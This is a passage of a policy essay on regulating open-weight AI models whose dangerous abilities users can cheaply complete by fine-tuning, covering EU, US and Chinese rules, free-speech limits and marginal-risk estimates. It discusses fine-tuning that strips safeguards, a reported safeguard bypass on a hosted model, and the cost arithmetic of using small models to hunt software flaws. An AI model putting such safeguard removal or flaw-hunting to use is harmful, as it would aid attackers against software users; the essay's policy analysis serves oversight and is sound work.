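Someone who completes a dangerous capability by modifying a model can make it available to everyone else only by publishing the modified model, so sites that host models are another place to intervene. Removing a modified model from Hugging Face has the same limits as taking down an original release.

The number of models is a serious obstacle to testing. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, and users increasingly upload altered models. At $1,000 each, testing two million models would cost $2 billion. A site could reasonably concentrate on copies of the few strongest base models, ask each uploader what the model was trained on, and hold back any trained on a dangerous subject until someone has tested them.

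The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the developer that uploads a model to a repository, rather than the repository itself, as the model's "provider", the party with the legal duties for a model under the EU's AI Act. This is sensible for documents about how the developer trained the model, which a hosting site would not have. But it means the Act does not make the repository responsible for an altered copy, even though the repository is best placed to stop that copy from spreading.

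Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that download models to confirm that a file is the one the original developer published by checking its cryptographic signature, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A repackaged model can lose its safeguards and still do its ordinary work equally well, so a customer may not notice the change. Signatures help a customer who wants the original, such as a hospital, but don't stop a user who is looking for the altered version.

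Some repositories also scan files for malicious code, which certain model formats can carry. F5 Labs, a security research group, warns in the same article that these scans don't guarantee safety. The scans are meant to protect the person who downloads the model, and a file with no malicious code can still contain a model that is good at designing weapons.

### California's SB 1047

If one company trains a model and someone else makes it dangerous, lawmakers have to decide which of them is responsible for preventing the harm. California's legislature proposed an answer in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

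The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the $10 million threshold.

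The bill also required the original developer to explain, before training, how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "covered model derivative" would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Because the developer had to consider what a derivative could do, the bill came close to treating a nearly finished capability as finished.

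The definition of a derivative had an odd gap, however. It covered unmodified copies and copies combined with other software but, read literally, covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost roughly $40 million. So the definition would include fine-tuning jobs costing between about $10 million and $40 million but leave out one that cost $1,000.

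The legislature probably didn't intend this. The duty to test for the effects of later modifications had no minimum cost, and the bill's supporters described the original developer's liability more broadly. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that if a malicious person made a safe model dangerous, its developer would be liable only if the model materially enabled that person. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not have caused the harm. In effect, a court would have had to estimate the release's marginal risk.

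*SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an earlier draft in which an altered model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the original developer would have remained responsible for alterations costing up to $250 million. Under the final bill, the person fine-tuning such a model would have become a developer at a much lower limit of $10 million. Calvin presents this limit as protection for open-source developers, since nobody who spent less would have had any duties under the bill.

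SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to ask about the customer's purpose. This check could have caught a company secretly building a new model, but not someone who used less computing power than the threshold to finish an existing one.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act is in force but does not settle who is responsible for a modified model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission filled this gap in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

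The European Commission treats a modification as a sign of significant change if it takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. It chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more computing power in a larger model, and because it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It expects a modification above the limit to involve a lot of new data and to change the systemic risk in ways that the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

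A modifier that crosses the limit has to document only its changes and new data. If the original model was classified as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks. The rule does not apply to a company that develops its own model further, because the Commission treats the result as the same model and the company remains responsible for it.

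When a customer uses a fine-tuning service, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. That factor would often make the company running the service responsible, which is sensible because the company can screen fine-tuning jobs.

### A small modification in numbers

Take a model with 500 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens that took 7.5 × 10²² operations, or about six for each weight and token. By the same rule:

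Original training = 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

One-third limit = 10²⁵ operations

Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens of specialised text, about as much as undid the filter in the much smaller models of *Deep Ignorance*:

Modification = 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 9 × 10²⁰ operations

At the prices assumed above, this costs about $1,250. Reaching the one-third limit would take 3.3 trillion tokens and about $14 million. The table compares the modification with the limits that officials and legislators have considered.

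| Limit | Operations | Multiple of the modification |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft, April 2025 | 3 × 10²¹ | About 3 |
| EU guidelines, if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 3,700 |
| EU guidelines, one third of the original | 10²⁵ | About 11,000 |
| SB 1047, for base models above 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁵, and more than $10 million | About 33,000 |

The first figure comes from Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The draft set one fixed limit for all models, and a bank that trained this model on a billion tokens of its own records would have reached that limit. The final rule exempts the bank, but it also exempts anyone who trains the model on the same amount of text about viruses.

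Much larger jobs also fall below the one-third limit. By Epoch AI's estimate, a company could probably give someone else's model as much extra training as the early reasoning models received and still stay under it.

The relative limit can also be low. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original computing would cost about $1.4 million, which is within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined. A modifier's duties therefore depend a good deal on how much the original developer spent on computing.

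### Who is responsible below the limit?

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing power. That is a fair criticism of the one-third figure, but it is only an indication. A $1,250 modification that gave a model a serious weapons capability would significantly change both its capabilities and its systemic risk, so the European Commission could in principle treat the modifier as a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this seem less likely, because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

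The Commission had good reasons to exclude small modifications. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson who noted that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. Requiring all of them to assess systemic risk would create a lot of work and add almost no safety.

The original provider still has duties when a modification falls below the limit. If its model has systemic risk, it must assess and reduce that risk for as long as the model is in use. The Commission set the limit because the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of small ones. On this reading, which the guidelines do not state outright, a European release of open weights would call for something like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test. The Commission has been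 able to enforce the rules for providers only since 2 August 2026. In its first formal requests for information, on 29 August, it asked about outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Making the original developer responsible works best when the modification was easy to predict. It works less well for the biology start-up in METR's example, which retrains a model extensively and publishes the result. If the start-up spent $3 million retraining the model in the calculation, it would be far below the one-third limit, yet it would know much more than the original developer about what its training had added. A company with customers would probably comply with a duty to test the new model, although a criminal would ignore it.

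Such a duty could depend on the subject of the training instead of the amount of computing. Anyone who trained an advanced model on virology data and wanted to publish it would have to test its biological abilities first, while a bank that trained one on account records would not. Product liability already gives companies some reason to test. Gomes points out that businesses that deploy a modified model can be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. But liability doesn't address non-commercial misuse, and it applies only after the harm, when others may already have copied the model.

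## Government rules on the release of weights

The US government has considered restricting the publication of model weights several times since 2023, but so far it has left developers free to publish. The European Union also allows publication but attaches duties to it. China's government encourages publication but is drafting export controls that may limit it.

A government rule on the release of weights has to specify which models it covers. Governments have mostly based this on the computing power used in training or on capabilities the model already shows. Computing power is only loosely related to danger, and a test of current capabilities misses what users will add later. A rule meant to cover nearly complete capabilities also has to consider what a model could do after further development.

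### NTIA's decision to monitor

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a class of general AI models that posed a serious risk to security or public health. The definition included any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, even if its developer had added safeguards. It therefore treated a capability that could easily be completed as already complete, much as US gun law does with the word "readily", but the order did not define "easily". The definition also covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights. It would have excluded the protein models whose filters researchers undid for less than $100, which had at most 3 billion. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

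The order had also asked for advice on models with public weights. NTIA collected 332 public comments and answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It assessed marginal risk, and NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Publishing the weights adds risk compared with keeping them closed.
- The risk is greater than that from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
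- Future releases add risk beyond that of the weights already in circulation.

Suppose that $5,000 of fine-tuning would make a new model good at breaking into computers. Publishing the weights would add risk compared with hosting the model, because a host could refuse the fine-tuning job. It would also add risk compared with existing tools if no search engine or small model gives comparable help. Whether it would add risk compared with models that people have already downloaded depends on how good the same $5,000 would make one of those. A regulator would need to know how much it costs to fine-tune both models to a dangerous level, and in 2024 nobody was measuring that.

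NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It worried that restrictions would slow research on AI safety and drive investment abroad, while developers in other countries kept publishing weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks came to outweigh the benefits, possibly by restricting access to some classes of model.

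NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after dangerous models had been released, because studies of published models reveal little about future ones. The delay is longer for a nearly complete capability, because tests of the published model may look reassuring until somebody completes the capability.

NTIA proposed watching leading indicators, signs of what open-weight models cannot do yet but will be able to do. The most important was the capability of the best closed models, together with the time open-weight models take to catch up. NTIA also wanted independent or government audits of the leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, and criteria for deciding which models to test before their weights were published. It set no figures, and it admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or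 respond to many of these risks.

Later measurements show how such an indicator could work. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open-weight Chinese model between June and September. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. GLM-5.3 may not have reached OpenAI's High threshold, but officials who followed the indicator would have had several months' notice that a model of roughly that kind was coming.

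The lag applies to open-weight models as a group. A government can take it as a warning that the next releases may be close to a threshold, but someone still has to test each model to find out how close it is.

### The export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, published the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which required licences to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States.

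The exemption for published weights followed an older principle of US export law, which generally leaves published technology uncontrolled, as it does free encryption software. Licensing downloads would also be difficult in practice, because an export licence normally covers a particular item going to a particular customer, and the developer of an open-weight model does not know who its customers are. BIS could have controlled these models only by forbidding publication or by requiring developers to check everyone who downloaded them.

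Gomes objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the controls. Read literally, the rule could require a company to get a licence before sending weights to one foreign data centre, but not before posting them online for everyone. The rule also exempted anyone who modified a published model and published the result, although this is the most likely way for a nearly complete capability to reach many people.

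The computing threshold would have missed many models even without the exemption. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is:

2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 3% of the threshold. An attacker who spent another $1 million on training, at $2 an hour, would add about 7 × 10²³ operations and bring the total to less than 4%. Finishing a dangerous capability can therefore greatly change what a model can do while barely bringing it closer to the computing threshold.

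BIS never enforced the licence requirements. They were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### US policy in 2026

The Commerce Department next applied export law to hosted models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials had heard of a safeguard bypass that exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

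Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The government acted here on a complete capability that people could get from the models by defeating a safeguard, so it did not need to predict any further training. But the legal basis is uncertain. Mondaq describes treating a model, or access to it, as an export as novel. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a provider has exported anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Sending a file of weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. The government may therefore have its strongest legal basis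 for restricting transfers of weights, which may also be the hardest for it to control in practice.

In August the administration settled on a voluntary review of new models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the review covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Open-weight models from US companies are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

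This review uses measured capability, which is a better guide to danger than computing power. But it would miss a closed model that excelled at biology, or a model just short of the state of the art, even if a month of fine-tuning would improve it further. The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend, because a company cannot withdraw them if a problem appears later.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. That seems right. OpenAI tested gpt-oss itself and then released it, so a testing requirement need not amount to a ban.

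Other US proposals depend mainly on where a model comes from. An article in Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that by November the administration was considering a milder measure, requiring US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Disclosure might discourage a company from using a Chinese model for customer service, but it would not affect an attacker.

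The leading US developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would create the outside check that the August review lacks. However, the evaluators would have to fine-tune the models as well as prompt them, and a promised release date could pressure the evaluators to finish early.

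State law has not replaced the withdrawn export rule. California's SB 53, which followed the vetoed SB 1047, is mainly a transparency law and does not require a licence to publish weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that SB 53 uses the same threshold as the export rule, 10²⁶ operations.

### European duties for open models

The EU's AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but not if the model has systemic risk. The provider of such a model may still publish the weights, but must test the model (including with adversarial methods), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

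Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, according to ChinaTalk. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, but well below the American threshold. gpt-oss-120b used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold because of its capabilities or reach, but it would first have to recognize that the model was dangerous.

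The EU's rules on modified models suggest that, for a model above the computing threshold, the duty to assess risk can extend to small modifications by users. The EU therefore uses computing power to decide which models need scrutiny, and can then consider their expected capability. This division is sensible because a developer knows its computing budget before training begins and an official can check it fairly easily. However, a smaller model may never be assessed in this way, even if users could cheaply complete a dangerous capability in it.

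The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that has published the weights can do little more than delete its own copy and ask repositories to do the same. The European rules can therefore have most of their effect only before release. This limit illustrates the argument by Özcan and colleagues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

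### China's support for openness and its draft controls

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness", and also for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that official support had contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue.

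Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the government already watches domestic online platforms closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen, would be more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, officials might require developers to filter training data instead of closing the models.

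He also suggests that Chinese officials may feel they have time. The best open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading US ones, so new dangers should appear in US models first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This is close to NTIA's idea of a leading indicator. It works less well if cheap fine-tuning can close much of the gap, because when a danger appears in a US model, weights that could be fine-tuned to the same level may already be public.

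On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would cover model weights. According to ChinaTalk, an exporter would need a licence for the core technology of any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register covered exports from the day of the announcement.

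No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold. Four had reached the size threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 was below the size threshold but might still be covered because of its ranking, since the draft allows rankings by overall performance, specialised ability, safety, usage and other measures. The ranking condition could therefore cover a small but dangerous model, but it could also cover a harmless model that is popular, and the draft does not specify which organisation's rankings count.

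Another part of the draft would regulate exports by ability, prohibiting those of technology for generating malicious code and restricting those of technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If officials judge only the model as released, a developer could comply by filtering the training data, as Tencent and Alibaba did, even if users could easily train the model to carry out cyberattacks.

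The ministries do not intend to end open releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The ministry also promises automatic licensing for open-source development, so developers could export their work once they had registered the export. Registration would create a record without testing whether a model is safe. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology also gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

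China's draft export controls would not cover ordinary access through a website or API, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft thus focuses on transfers of the model itself, whereas the US order of June cut off access to a model that stayed on its developer's computers. The Chinese approach fits the special risk of open weights better, although automatic licensing may remove most of its effect.

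### Nearly complete models that the rules would miss

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Nearly complete model it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Dangerous capability, present or easily added, in a general model with tens of billions of weights | A small biology model, or one that takes a skilled team months to finish |
| US export rule, 2025 (withdrawn) | More than 10²⁶ operations and closed weights | Any model with published weights |
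| US voluntary review, 2026 | State-of-the-art cyber ability in a closed model | Any US open-weight model, or a closed one slightly behind the leaders |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | A model like gpt-oss-120b, unless the Commission designates it |
| China's draft, 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion weights, a top-ten ranking, or specified cyber functions | A smaller model outside the rankings that gains the function through fine-tuning |

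Lowering the computing thresholds would catch more of these models but would also cover many harmless ones. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would include gpt-oss-120b, along with any model of similar size that had learned nothing dangerous. A government could reduce the burden on harmless models by requiring only a cheap screening test at the lower threshold, followed by a serious attempt at fine-tuning for models that do well on the test.

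### Control after publication

Once people have copies of a model's weights, a government can no longer control the weights, but it can control some of what people need to use them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the department wanted to stop China and other countries from getting around existing controls by renting chips in foreign data centres.

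Chip controls can hinder a large training run, but cheap fine-tuning needs very little hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 buys 500 chip-hours, which is less than three days on a machine with eight chips. Chip controls therefore offer the most protection when a capability is expensive to finish, which is also when releasing the weights is least worrying.

Governments can also regulate companies that host models. Z.AI sells access to its models through Amazon Web Services, for example, and the US government could forbid that. A ban would mostly affect law-abiding customers, since an attacker could run a private copy. Governments could not realistically find the copies of a popular model. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than a billion downloads, according to The National Law Review, and the Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from them.

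Export controls are also limited because they apply only when something goes to another country or a foreign person. They do not cover an American who downloads an American model, completes a dangerous capability and uses it in the United States. An article in Just Security makes this objection and adds that a model would no longer be open if every user's identity had to be checked. To prevent domestic misuse, a government would have to restrict publication itself, which raises a constitutional question in the United States.

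### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get the government's permission before publishing. Some commenters on NTIA's inquiry argued that the amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), for example, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs because programmers use source code to exchange ideas.

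*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code because they function mainly as instructions for a machine. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody learns much by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It suggests that the licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants could serve as a template for AI.

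Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression, though it admits the point is contestable. If a court agreed, the government would face strict scrutiny and would have to show that its rule served a compelling purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that ChatGPT's answer is hard to see as one person's message to another when it names Paul as the best Beatle, since the user and everyone at OpenAI may disagree, but it accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive for a commercial model that people download as a tool, but less so for a small model that a scientist publishes to let others check a result, because the weights are then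 part of the evidence for the scientist's claim.

A nearly complete capability would be particularly hard to restrict under strict scrutiny, because the model is not yet dangerous and the harm depends on what someone else does later. A computing threshold would be a poor justification because it covers many models that nobody could easily make dangerous. A malicious fine-tuning test of the particular model would be a much better one. The rule would also have to state clearly how much additional work by users it considers, or a judge might find it vague, as Judge O'Connor found the word "readily" in the gun rules.

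In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. One model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a court.

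If weights had the same protections, a government agency would have to prove quickly that somebody could finish the capability. If its tests were inconclusive, the developer could publish. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead treated a model as over the threshold until the company could show otherwise. A company can apply that presumption to its own models, but a US agency might not be allowed to impose it on someone who wants to publish.

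## Whether restriction is worth its cost

An American court might require the government to prove that a model adds danger before stopping its publication. Many researchers and companies think any restriction on weights, even one a developer imposes on itself, should meet a similar test. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this view in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, arguing that a release should be judged by its marginal risk compared with search engines, older software and existing models.

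### What a release adds

Their framework for estimating marginal risk has six steps:

- Identify the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
- Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
- Identify the defences that already exist.
- Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
- Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
- State the assumptions and uncertainties.

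Kapoor and his co-authors applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that the research was not good enough to establish how much risk open-weight models added. Researchers disagreed partly because they had looked at different steps and made different assumptions.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with only a search engine, 1.2% with the best open-weight model already available, and 1.5% with a new one. Releasing the new model adds 0.3 percentage points. A study that compared the new model with a search engine would report 0.5 points, and a study with no comparison would report 1.5.

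For a nearly complete capability, the right comparison is between the new and old models after an attacker has tried to complete the capability in each, for example by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised the attacker's chance of success to 3% with the new model and 2.8% with the old one, releasing the new model would add only 0.2 percentage points, even though it is close to being seriously dangerous. If the same fine-tuning left the chance with the old model at 1.2%, the release would add 1.8 points.

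The objection is valid against many claims about AI risk. In the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, novices with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as novices with AI, so a count of successes in the AI group alone would have been very misleading. But a lack of good research doesn't show that the marginal risk is low. Small additions can also accumulate over successive releases. Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer has some reason to want the evidence first.

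Nvidia uses a looser form of the argument in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), saying that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but people can still do much more harm with open models because nobody can monitor their use.

Since marginal risk falls as substitutes appear, the value of a restriction also depends on how long they take to arrive.

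### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so at first it released only the smallest version.

| Date in 2019 | Release |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI releases the version with 124 million weights |
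| May | OpenAI releases the version with 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases the version with 774 million |
| 22 August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen release their own copy of the largest version |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the largest version, with 1.5 billion |

Gokaslan and Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, estimated that training their copy cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for a little over six months. It withheld its own model for another eleven weeks, but this achieved much less.

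In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, since people could already write propaganda and spam without it. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies. The outcome of the staged release is consistent with both explanations.

OpenAI and its partners did learn about misuse and detection in the meantime. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, an early example of users cheaply adding a harmful ability to an open-weight model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

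OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2, often described as needless alarm, is better evidence about how long a restriction lasts than about whether restrictions are needed, because the harm OpenAI feared was mild compared with that of a biological weapon.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Open-weight models now take about as long to catch up as they did with GPT-2. Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

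This method sets a fairly low bar for open-weight models. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the scores from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports results on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One network requires the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

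Two other groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
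| Lyptus Research, offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus Research also found that the length of the offensive tasks leading models can do has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. On that measure, open-weight models are about one doubling behind.

The true gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Companies with hosted models also don't always release their best ones, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview showed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

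There are also reasons to think the gap is smaller. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that the standard tests use simple software instead of the more elaborate tools that developers train their models to use. Neither Epoch AI nor AISI trained the open-weight models further to find out how much capability a determined user could add. The decision to restrict a nearly complete capability should depend on the lag that remains after such training, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

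These lags describe how long the developer of a hosted model can keep an ability from becoming widely available. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should instead compare its model with the next open-weight release, which may be only weeks away. Two strong Chinese models came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss.

An attacker may also pay much less once an open-weight model catches up. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Claude.

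### Could smaller models find what Mythos Preview found?

Some critics argued that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview had gained no time. In April 2026 the security company AISLE isolated the relevant code for several software flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, including open-weight ones. All eight models it tried, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time, recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD.

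AISLE had made the task much easier by supplying the right piece of code, whereas Anthropic's model had to find the flaw without that help. A model that recognises a flaw when shown it may also flag sound code. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, or small units of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A small model spots that flaw 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. Running it on the whole program would produce about 1,000 false alarms, probably along with the real flaw. At an hour per alarm, checking them would take an expert about half a year.

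A capable attacker could, however, automate much of that checking with software that tests whether each suspected flaw makes the program misbehave. Running all 20,000 functions through the small model would cost about $4, at 2,000 tokens per function and 10 cents per million tokens. AISLE's result therefore suggests that open-weight models already had an important part of the ability in April, and that users might supply much of the rest with good software, though it doesn't show that anyone had done so. Writing a working attack is also harder than recognising a flaw, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at it.

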